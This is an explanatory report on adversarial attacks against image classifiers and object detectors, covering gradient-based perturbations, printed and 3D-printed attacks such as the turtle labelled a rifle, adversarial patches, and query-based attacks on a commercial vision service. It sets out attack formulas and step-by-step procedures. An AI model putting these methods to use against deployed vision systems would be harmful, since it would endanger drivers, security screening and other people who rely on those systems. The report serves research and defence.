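# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning systems in safety-critical settings: autonomous driving and image classification

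## How image classifiers work and how an adversarial attack fools them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation, and in the best-known cases it is too slight for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image-recognition networks in 2013. Others have since produced adversarial examples for speech recognition and text analysis, but images remain the most studied case. They also have the clearest connection to safety, because driver-assistance systems, security cameras and hospital software all act on the output of image-recognition models.

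### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. A 224-by-224-pixel image, a common input size for image classifiers, has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each category it covers.

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the scores in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. Units in the early layers take in small areas of the picture, and later layers combine their outputs. The last layer produces the scores, a standard formula converts them into percentages that add up to 100, and the category with the highest percentage becomes the label. That percentage is called the "confidence", but labels with 99% confidence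 are not necessarily right 99% of the time. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) uses SqueezeNet, a small network with 18 layers and 1,000 categories, as its demonstration. SqueezeNet's developers trained it on over a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection.

Training sets the model's weights. The training program feeds in a labelled picture and computes the loss, a number that is large when the correct category gets a low score. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of pictures many times. This procedure does not separate the patterns a person would want the model to use from the rest. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, explains that the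 system learns everything it can from the data.

### Turning the gradient on the image

An attacker can use the same calculation to change the image while keeping the model's weights fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has 150,528 entries, one for each colour value, and each entry gives the effect on the loss of slightly increasing that value. The attacker uses these entries to adjust the image in ways that increase the loss, which training reduces.

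Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as an optimisation problem. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the weights, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation. The attacker's task is then to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The condition means that no single colour value may change by more than ε. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could swap in a photograph of a different animal and the new label would be correct. The limit only roughly captures whether two images look the same to a person. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that under this rule, changing one corner pixel by ε counts as much as changing every pixel by ε, though the two changes do not look equally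 large.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gives an approximate answer in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Every colour value moves by the maximum allowed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack needs only one gradient calculation.

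A single step relies on the gradient staying much the same along the way. Projected gradient descent drops that assumption by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Because the loss surface of a neural network has many separate peaks, Mądry and colleagues tested whether the result depends heavily on where the search begins. They started the method from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations but at very similar losses, with no outliers. This suggests that an attacker using gradients alone would struggle to find a worse perturbation, though it does not prove that none exists.

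In the standard illustration, Goodfellow and colleagues applied the one-step method to a photograph of a panda. They attacked GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with ε set to 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). A person cannot tell the two pictures apart. Because confidence was higher for the wrong label than for the right one, a system that discards low-confidence answers would have let this error through.

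The formula above only pushes the image away from "panda", without aiming for "gibbon". To get a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and changes the image to reduce the loss instead of increasing it. Lohn did this with a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common classifier had labelled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence. After Lohn altered the photograph using projected gradient descent, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Lohn used openly published techniques and a free online graphics processor.

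### Why changes too small to see add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial attacks work because small changes to many inputs add up. In a simple linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, so adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If each entry of η has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, every term is positive and the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

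Suppose n is 150,528, m is 0.01, and each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 0.01. Each change then adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together they add about 15. In a classifier that turns scores into percentages in the usual way, shifting the gap between two categories' scores by 15 multiplies the odds between them by more than three million.

If the sign of each change is instead chosen at random and its size stays the same, the contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are all of similar size, the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.04, which changes the odds by about 4%. The aligned perturbation produces a shift √n times as large, here about 388 times, although both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount.

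This explains why ordinary sensor noise, which is unlikely to line up with the weights, rarely disturbs a classifier. For the same reason, training on noisy images helps little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise of size ε added, and the one-step attack still produced an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without the noise. The same account may also explain why one perturbation can fool several models. Networks trained for the same task should end up with similar weights, so a perturbation that fools one should also fool others. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

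But the linear account has not held up well as a full explanation. Tanay and Griffin observed that when an image gets larger, the original score w·x grows along with the shift w·η, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by more than 50, and a linear classifier became no easier to fool, as far as a viewer could see. Whether a shift of 15 is large therefore depends on how far apart the scores normally are.

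They also built a linear task that has no adversarial examples. Each picture is random noise on its left half and either solid black or solid white on its right half. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and give equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker can change its answer only by turning a black half grey and then white, which would change a person's answer too. Having many inputs and a linear model is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, because the model must also give weight to directions that people disregard.

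Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, challenged the assumption more directly. A network of the kind described above is made of many linear pieces joined at creases, and they developed a way to find every crease on the straight line between two inputs. On small networks, the line from a test image to its one-step adversarial version crossed many pieces. For digits, the creases were typically 36% denser than along a line in a random direction. The gradient along the line to the adversarial image differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250% on average. The one-step method still works, perhaps because it uses only the signs of the gradient, but "too linear" describes these networks poorly.

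### Patterns that people do not perceive

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a rival explanation that locates the cause in the data. Classifiers are trained only for accuracy, so if a faint texture occurs more often in pictures of cats, a classifier will use it, even if people cannot see it. Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern robust if it still indicates the correct label after the worst perturbation within the limit, and non-robust if it helps classify ordinary pictures but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label.

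Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They perturbed each training picture until a standard network assigned it to another, randomly chosen category, then relabelled it to match. A person would see dogs marked as ships and frogs marked as trucks. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% expected from guessing.

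A second version of the experiment addressed the possibility that a trace of the visible content had leaked into the new labels. All the pictures of one category received the same wrong label, so anything visible pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%, which is hard to explain unless the perturbations carried real information about the categories.

On this view, adversarial examples transfer between models because separately trained models learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five network designs, and transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the relabelled pictures. This is a concern for reliability because part of a classifier's measured accuracy comes from the same patterns that an attacker exploits.

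Ilyas and colleagues allowed that other causes might exist, and later work has found at least one. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of the same network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on one copy also shifted the outputs of the others. Attacks that did so were using patterns in the data, while the rest exploited quirks of one copy's weights. Very small perturbations often exploited quirks, and larger ones mostly exploited data patterns. After random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes like those used in training, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label, but about 86% of those built not to transfer between copies went back to the correct one, so attacks that rely on quirks would be of little use to an attacker who has to work through a camera.

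A third proposal attributes adversarial examples to how networks store patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that a layer can represent more patterns than it has units if the patterns overlap. An attacker can then slightly activate many irrelevant patterns, and the overlaps add up to change the one that matters. In very small artificial networks, more overlap went with more vulnerability. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected this to the account of Ilyas and colleagues by finding that networks trained to withstand attack discarded exactly the 70 features out of 100 that the experiment had designated as non-robust. Those features were thirty times fainter than the others by design, which makes the result less striking, and nobody has yet repeated it on a real classifier. Elimadi still describes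 the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

### What the attacker knows, changes and wants

A claim that an attack "works" means little without its threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can change and wants.

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its weights and therefore its gradients. All the formulas above are for white-box attacks. A black-box attack doesn't use the model's internals and may, for example, rely only on its outputs. The attacker can query the model many times and see how its answers change. Another method relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack computed on one model to work on another. The attacker builds or downloads a similar model, computes the perturbation there and tries it on the real target. Mądry and colleagues treat transfer as the weaker attack, but it can still cause many errors.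 Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve digit-reading networks and attacked the average with perturbations computed on just one of them. The error rate was 87.9%, compared with 91.1% when they attacked all twelve together.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one specific wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do. Targeted attacks are harder. The distinction matters for road signs because misreading a stop sign as a warning sign may do less harm than misreading it as a speed limit. Attack success rate is the share of trials, or of video frames, in which an attack achieves its stated goal, so two rates can be compared only if the attacks have comparable goals.

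Outside the laboratory, the most important assumption is what the attacker can change. A digital attack edits the image file or the camera signal, while a physical attack changes the scene that the camera records. The panda is an extreme example of a digital attack. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) notes that such perturbations are often too small to change any pixel as a monitor displays it, and that a small rotation or rescaling usually restores the original label. A physical attack must still work despite changes in angle, distance and light, as well as the camera's own processing. OpenAI describes an early sign that this is possible, in which a picture of a washing machine was printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone, and a classifier labelled it a safe. Stronger physical attacks either optimise the perturbation over many simulated views at once (expectation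 over transformation) or concentrate a conspicuous change in one printed region (an adversarial patch).

### The classifier inside a car

In a car, the image model is one part of a longer chain. Cameras, in some vehicles together with radar or laser sensors, record the surroundings many times a second. Perception software finds the lane lines in each frame (lane detection) and locates vehicles, pedestrians and signs. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts these into steering, acceleration and braking. The perception models output lines and boxes as well as labels, but they are also neural networks, so an attacker can use their gradients in the same way with a different loss. Whether the resulting error changes how the car drives depends on the rest of the chain. In Lohn's example, a car that misreads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit may still stop because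 its radar or laser sensor detects crossing traffic.

The consequences of an attack also depend on how much of the driving is automated. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Such systems typically include automated lane centring, which steers the car to the middle of the detected lane. A driverless car, at Level 4 or above, performs the whole driving task without needing anyone inside to step in, though a Level 4 car does so only within set areas and conditions. When an attack succeeds against a Level 2 car, the remaining safeguard is an attentive driver with enough time to react. In a driverless car, the other sensors and the planning software have to catch the mistake.

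## Printed objects and patches: the turtle classified as a rifle

Researchers first assumed that an attacker could feed an image file straight into a neural network. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested what happens when the image reaches the network through a camera instead. They printed adversarial examples, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to the network.

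A perturbation can reasonably be expected to fail on paper, because it has to stay aligned with the model's weights, and printing and photographing it disturb that alignment. A printer cannot reproduce every colour in the file, so some of the changes vanish or come out wrong. When the camera moves back, each of its pixels averages several printed dots, which smooths out the differences between them. When it tilts or shifts, the changes land on different pixels from those the attacker intended. Room light brightens or dims the whole pattern, and the camera sensor adds random noise that can be as large as the perturbation.

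### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with full knowledge of its weights. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive printing. They printed the altered pictures beside the originals on an office printer and photographed the pages in normal indoor light, with a phone held roughly straight in front of them. Software then straightened each photograph using markers in the corners of the sheet and cut out the individual pictures.

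They compared three attacks: the one-step fast gradient sign method, a version that repeats it in small steps, and a small-step version that aims for the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability for the picture. The table gives results for the largest perturbation they printed, in which no colour value changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each row is based on 102 randomly chosen pictures.

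| Attack | Originals labelled correctly, photographed | Altered pictures labelled correctly, as files | Altered pictures labelled correctly, photographed | Successful attacks undone by printing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Small steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Small steps, least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The one-step attack worked almost as well after printing. The least-likely-label attack, which had fooled the classifier on 99% of the files, lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues think this is because repeated small steps find subtler perturbations, which depend on exact pixel values. They also ran the test on pictures for which the attack had already produced a wrong label with at least 80% confidence on the file, the ones an attacker free to choose would start with. Selecting these pictures made the one-step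 attack more likely to survive printing, which undid only 5.1% of its successes, but made the least-likely-label attack less likely to survive, with 87.5% of its successes undone.

Smaller perturbations fooled the classifier less often. When the perturbation limit was 4 instead of 16, the classifier recognised 75.8% of the photographed pictures altered by the least-likely-label attack, compared with 76.8% of the originals.

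To find out which part of the process undid the attacks, the researchers simulated several distortions one at a time. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks for the first two methods and fewer than 20% for the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80% or 90% of the small-step attacks.

The printed pictures also fooled a phone app running a different model, in the demonstration that produced the washing machine example mentioned earlier. But the conditions of the main experiment favored the attacker, because the camera faced the page and the software removed most of the remaining tilt. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) accordingly describes the attack as working only in limited settings. Kurakin and colleagues also counted any wrong label as a success, and an untargeted attack on ImageNet often only swaps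 one breed of dog for another. Their figures do not measure whether a label chosen by the attacker survives printing.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the procedure with six pictures and a newer phone, and unadapted attacks did even worse: the classifier labelled the photographed pictures correctly. The difference from the 2016 result may come from the equipment or from the small number of pictures. Either way, an attacker could not count on an ordinary perturbation still working after it was printed.

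### Optimising over many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the printing and viewing conditions part of the attack. Their method, expectation over transformation, searches for one perturbation that works on average across a range of conditions that the attacker specifies in advance. The attacker's task is to

maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′))] over x′, subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε.

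Here x is the original, x′ is the altered version and y* is the label the attacker wants. The transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, is drawn at random from a collection T. P is the probability the classifier gives to y*, d measures how different two images look, and E is the average over T. Maximising log P is the same as minimising the loss for the target label, as in the targeted attacks described earlier. If T contained only the transformation that leaves the image unchanged, the formula would describe an ordinary digital attack.

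For a solid object, x is the texture, a flat picture that wraps around the object's surface, and t(x) is a view of the object from one camera position. The limit therefore applies to the views, where a person would notice a change, and not to the flat texture. The computation runs in a loop:

1. The program samples a set of conditions from T: the object's rotation and position, the camera distance, the lighting and the background.
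2. It renders the object under those conditions. Once the conditions are fixed, every pixel in the view is a weighted mix of texture pixels plus a constant, so t(x) = Mx + b, where M and b depend on the pose. That makes it easy to trace the effect of each texture pixel on the result.
3. It measures the loss, meaning how far the classifier is from giving the target label, along with how much the view differs from a view of the unaltered object.
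4. It averages these results over many sampled views. Athalye and colleagues used 40 at a time, reusing some from one round to the next because new poses were slow to compute.
5. It changes the texture slightly in the direction that improves the average, then starts again.

In practice Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a penalty, and maximised

E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂].

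LAB is a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches the difference a person sees. A larger λ makes the altered object look more like the original but makes the attack harder.

The averaging discards changes that help from one angle and hurt from another, leaving patterns that push the classifier towards the target label from most angles. A texture that has to work under more varied conditions generally needs a larger perturbation, which makes it more visible. The method doesn't guarantee that the texture will work under conditions outside T.

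The method worked well in simulation. Athalye and colleagues altered each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs to make the classifier, again Inception-v3, give it a randomly chosen target label. They tested each altered photograph under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise, and the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. They then took ten digital 3D models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, and computed textures for 20 random targets each. Over 100 random poses per texture, the average success rate was 83.4%. The rate varied widely among the 200 textures, and some did much worse than average.

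### The turtle and the baseball

For the physical test, Athalye and colleagues had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in full colour. They drew the target labels at random and got "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. Because colours varied noticeably between prints, they added random colour errors to the simulated conditions, along with camera noise and stronger changes in lighting. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

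| Object | Target label | Given the target label | Given another wrong label | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so neither the printing nor the shape of the objects explains the errors. It classified the adversarial turtle as a rifle, the attack's target, in 82% of the photographs. It gave the turtle a wrong label in 98%, even though any of ImageNet's five turtle categories would have counted as correct. The attack was less reliable with the baseball, but the model still labelled it correctly in only 10% of the photographs.

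When the attack failed to produce the target label, the classifier often chose a related one. After "rifle", the turtle's most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The baseball was often labeled "coffee" or "bakery". The textures seem to have had features that the classifier associates with guns or coffee in general, which fits the view that attacks exploit patterns the classifier really uses. The target labels were chosen at random, so "rifle" was not picked because a turtle's shape suggests one.

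The experiment covered only two objects and one classifier, whose weights the attackers knew. The photographs were not a random sample of viewpoints, so the percentages do not estimate the chance of error in another room. The simulated backgrounds were plain colours. Athalye and colleagues required only that a person could still recognise the object, and they acknowledge that some of their perturbations are noticeable. They expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of the printer's errors, would have allowed subtler ones.

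The turtle showed that a change of viewpoint does not dependably protect a classifier. Before it, one could reasonably argue that a classifier would soon identify an object correctly as the camera moved around it. A turtle mistaken for a rifle might set off a false alarm, but the opposite error, as in a digital attack that got rifles labelled as a helicopter, would let a weapon through.

### A patch that works in any scene

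The turtle's texture was designed for one object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a conspicuous sticker that anyone can print and place in a scene, and that makes a classifier label the picture "toaster" whatever else is in it.

The method is a variant of expectation over transformation. A function A takes a patch p, applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes the result over an image x at location l. The best patch is

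p̂ = arg max over p of E[log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))],

where the average now runs over images and locations as well as transformations. Averaging over images forces the patch to work against any background. The formula has no penalty for visible change, since the patch replaces whatever was underneath. The attacker accepts a limit on area in place of a limit on how far each colour value may move.

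Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how image classification is set up. A photograph may show several objects, but the classifier has to give one label, so it learns to detect the most prominent one. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. To demonstrate this, they photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the patch to the table as a printed sticker, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

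This helps the attacker, who needs no knowledge of the scene, lighting or camera angle and could compute a patch once and publish it for other people to print. A person may well notice the sticker but might take it for art, and many systems run without anyone checking each image. In a workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues give the example of an airport camera used to detect weapons and laptops, where a conspicuous patch could cause harm before anyone understood its purpose. They also disguised patches as tie-dye patterns with a peace sign, and these kept much of their effect.

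A patch's success depends heavily on its size. In *Adversarial patch* (2018), Brown and colleagues tested patches on five ImageNet classifiers. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places in 400 test images. In the white-box tests they optimised a patch on the same models they attacked, and in the black-box test they optimised it on four models and attacked the fifth. They published the success rates only as a graph. A summary of the paper describes the white-box patches as very successful even when they covered only 10% of the image, and far more effective than a photograph of a real toaster.

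*Tutorial 10* in the UvA DL Notebooks, from a University of Amsterdam course, repeats the white-box experiment and gives exact figures. It tests patches for five target labels against ResNet34, another ImageNet classifier. The patches could appear anywhere in the image but were always upright, and they were not printed.

| Target label | Patch covers 2% of image | Patch covers 4.6% | Patch covers 8% |
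|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 48.9% | 90.5% | 98.6% |
| Goldfish | 69.5% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| School bus | 78.8% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Lipstick | 43.4% | 86.1% | 96.4% |
| Pineapple | 79.7% | 94.5% | 98.7% |

For most targets, a patch covering 2% of the image made the classifier output the target label about half the time or more. The choice of target mattered mainly at the smallest patch size.

Black-box results are weaker. The largest pineapple patch succeeded 98.7% of the time on the original network but 65.3% when applied unchanged to a different one, DenseNet121. This test covered only one patch and one other model, and both networks had learned from the same photographs. Brown and colleagues tried their printed toaster patch on a phone app whose model they had not used to make it, and it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. This may be partly because they had not adapted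 the patch to the printer's colours.

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, measured transfer on a larger scale. They optimised ten patches jointly on three older networks, with each patch covering about 5% of the image, and tested them on 127 models. On ordinary models outside the original three, the patches caused a modest drop in accuracy and reached their target label less often, although the target tended to rise among the models' top five or ten guesses even when it did not come first. On models trained on adversarial examples, targeted success was close to zero, but accuracy still fell by about as much as on ordinary models. An attacker who doesn't know the model can therefore expect to cause some mistakes but has much less control over which ones. Patches optimised on newer networks might transfer better, so these results are not an upper limit.

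### How much a patch loses in a real room

Most published success rates come from patches pasted digitally into image files. Several groups have compared these results with results from printed patches, mostly using object detectors. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns it a label and a confidence score. Attacks on detectors usually try to lower that score until the detector no longer reports the object.

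*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory attack on two detectors using patches for five objects: a small car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence was 0.97. Adding the patches digitally lowered it to 0.66. Printing the same patches on a professional machine costing about $35,000 and placing them on the real objects lowered it only to 0.90, a drop less than a quarter as large.

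Biton and colleagues identified two causes. Printing changed the colours, and 99% of the pixels in a patch differed between the digital version and a photograph of the print. The scene was also unstable. When they photographed the same objects every 30 seconds under constant light, 78% of the pixels changed between one picture and the next. Both percentages count any change, however tiny, so they exaggerate the problem. The choice of attack also matters. DPatch, one of the two attacks, came from work that had tested it only digitally. The other, designed to be more robust, lost about as large a share of its effect, but it had been weaker to begin with.

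In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) separated the conditions more carefully. They arranged a fixed indoor scene with a few household objects and a printed patch meant to stop the detector YOLOv3 from recognising anything near it. They then varied one condition at a time, once in the room and once by editing the image. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

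Changes in geometry had similar effects in both settings, although the digital patch was stronger throughout. Larger patches worked better. The patch still worked when the researchers turned it away from the camera by up to about 40°, but not when they rotated it by more than 20° in its own plane, like a steering wheel. Changes in light and colour affected the physical and digital patches differently. The physical patch stopped working altogether in overexposed pictures, while the same range of brightness did not affect the digital patch. The physical patch also failed under blue to violet light. In one comparison under coloured light, the detector scored 0.40 in the real room and 0.14 in the digital imitation, a difference of about 64%. The researchers had trained a small neural network on only 28 pictures to make the imitation as close as possible.

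Expectation over transformation can only average over conditions that a program can simulate. Rotation and size are easy to simulate, but the way coloured light reflects off ink, paper and surrounding objects is not, so adding more random colour shifts to T may not close the gap.

Printed patches can still be very effective. Schack and colleagues also tested the later detector YOLOv5 with a type of patch that has to overlap its target. When a 7 cm square patch printed on ordinary paper faced the camera, YOLOv5 no longer detected a cup or a bottle. Its confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.19 for a person in a picture, but only from 0.81 to 0.51 for a potted plant. Tilting the patch on the cup by 60° brought confidence in the cup back to between 0.4 and 0.6. All the tests were in one room, so they provide little evidence about the effects of weather, sunlight or movement.

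*REAP* (2023) tests patch attacks on over 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. A program adds patches to the signs, matching their perspective and lighting. Success in simpler simulations did not predict success in this more realistic test, and patch attacks looked like a smaller threat than earlier work had implied. Because the patches are added digitally, the test leaves out any effects of printing and photographing them.

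### Optimising in the physical scene

When simulation is too inaccurate, an attacker can take measurements from the real scene instead. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, the study in which ordinary perturbations stopped working once printed, also tested this approach. An attacker cannot compute a gradient through a printer and a phone camera, because there is no exact formula for what they do. The method therefore takes the classifier's predictions from photographs of the printed page, then passes the gradient back to the file as if printing had changed nothing. This approximation is crude, but with perturbations no larger than before, it reduced the classifier's accuracy on photographs to zero in many cases. The same perturbations worked poorly on the original files, because the attack had fitted them to the printer and camera.

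Biton and colleagues used a projector to display patches on the target object instead of printing them. A camera photographed the object, and a program used the photograph to update the patch before the next round. In one set of laboratory tests, printed patches left the detector's confidence at 1.00 for the stop sign and 0.96 for the car. Projected patches lowered it to 0 and 0.16.

Better optimisation may not explain all of that improvement. By one standard measure, projection changed the camera image about four times as much as the printed patches did, perhaps because light spilled beyond the patch. Some of the effect may be glare. The method also needs a stationary target with a suitable surface and a clear line of sight. The projected patch removed the detection entirely on white, light grey and yellow cups, but lowered the confidence by less than half on orange and blue ones. Biton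 and colleagues made the method work outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign, under specific conditions.

Viewpoint remained a problem. Using both lenses of a stereo camera and keeping the higher score raised the laboratory car's confidence from 0.16 to 0.59. The lenses sit side by side in one housing, and a camera on a moving vehicle moves farther between frames than the distance between the two lenses.

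## Attacks on weapon recognition, surveillance and medical images

In December 2017 labsix, the group of MIT students behind the printed turtle, announced a way to fool Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a short list of labels with scores for each image a customer uploads. Morris (2017) reported in *How Google AI Was Tricked* that the group had altered a photograph of four machine guns, with changes people could not see, until the service labelled it as probably a helicopter. The group also got the service to label an image of skiers as a dog. The students had no access to Google's model in either case.

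Neither the helicopter nor the turtle experiment tested whether a real weapon can pass a security camera as something else, though people sometimes mention the two together as if someone had shown this. The helicopter attack was digital: the students edited an image file and did not put a gun in front of a camera. The turtle experiment produced the opposite error, with a harmless object classified as a "rifle".

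### Estimating a gradient from a service's answers

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can still estimate its gradient from the model's outputs. The obvious way is to change one colour value at a time and record how the score changes. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, estimating a single gradient this way takes more than 150,000 queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) describes a cheaper way, based on a technique called natural evolution strategies. The attacker changes every colour value at once, in a random pattern, and checks whether the score for the target label goes up or down. A common form of the estimate is

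g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(y* | x + σuᵢ) − P(y* | x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

Here x is the current image, y* is the target label and P is the score the model gives that label. Each uᵢ is a random pattern the size of the image, σ sets how strongly the attacker applies it, and n is the number of patterns. The attacker tests each pattern twice, adding it to the image once and subtracting it once. A pattern that barely affects the score gets a weight near zero, and one that raises it substantially gets a large weight. The weighted average points roughly along the true gradient, so the attacker can use it in place of that gradient in projected gradient descent. Each estimate is noisy, but an attack made of many small steps can tolerate a lot of noise. labsix found that the method needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks.

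The attacker can use each score to work out which way to move. This makes the process more effective than guessing a password by brute force, to which Morris compared it, because a wrong password gives no hint of how close the guess was.

Google's service posed a further problem. It returned only a few top labels, in varying number, with scores on a scale it did not explain. "Helicopter" does not appear in the list for a photograph of guns, so at the start the attacker has no helicopter score to raise. labsix got round this by working backwards:

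1. Start with a picture of the target, which the service already labels correctly.
2. Move the picture slightly towards the photograph of the guns, but only as far as the target label stays in the list.
3. Estimate the gradient from queries and use it to push the target's score back up.
4. Repeat until the picture is so close to the photograph of the guns that a person sees no difference.

The announcement gives no query count for the Google images. A later paper by the same group, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), measured how many queries were needed to attack Inception-v3, the classifier that the turtle fooled. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the model returned all its scores, about 49,600 when it returned only the highest, and about 2.7 million when it returned labels without scores. A paying customer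 could afford the first two, but a provider looking for tens of thousands of nearly identical uploads would probably notice them.

### A patch on the weapon itself

The worrying attack on a checkpoint or school camera would be a printed pattern on the gun, but no published test appears to show one making a system misclassify a real rifle. The nearest work, *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), concerns luggage scanners. The researchers placed small 3D-printed metal objects in bags near prohibited items, which made X-ray detectors miss more of those items. They used metal because an X-ray image shows an object's shape and material but not the ink on its surface.

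The patches that hid cups and bottles from a detector indoors suggest that a patch on a gun could work at close range. But a rifle is narrow and has little flat surface, and the hands of the person carrying it cover part of that. Without a test, any estimate of the risk, high or low, is a guess.

### Patches on a Jeep in the desert

Military users want to recognise vehicles from the air, where the camera may be far away and its angle keeps changing. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial patches under these conditions. Most of the team worked at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. They hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert.

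They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, with full knowledge of the weights. Their patch does not have to cover its target, unlike the ones that hid a cup. It draws false detections onto itself and is meant to stop the detector from reporting real objects nearby. They first added the patches digitally to test images like those each detector was trained on. The table gives mean average precision for the three versions they had adapted to overhead images. It omits the fourth, which scored zero even without a patch.

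| Images the detector learned from | No patch | Large patch of random colours | Small computed patch | Large computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Low-flying drone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

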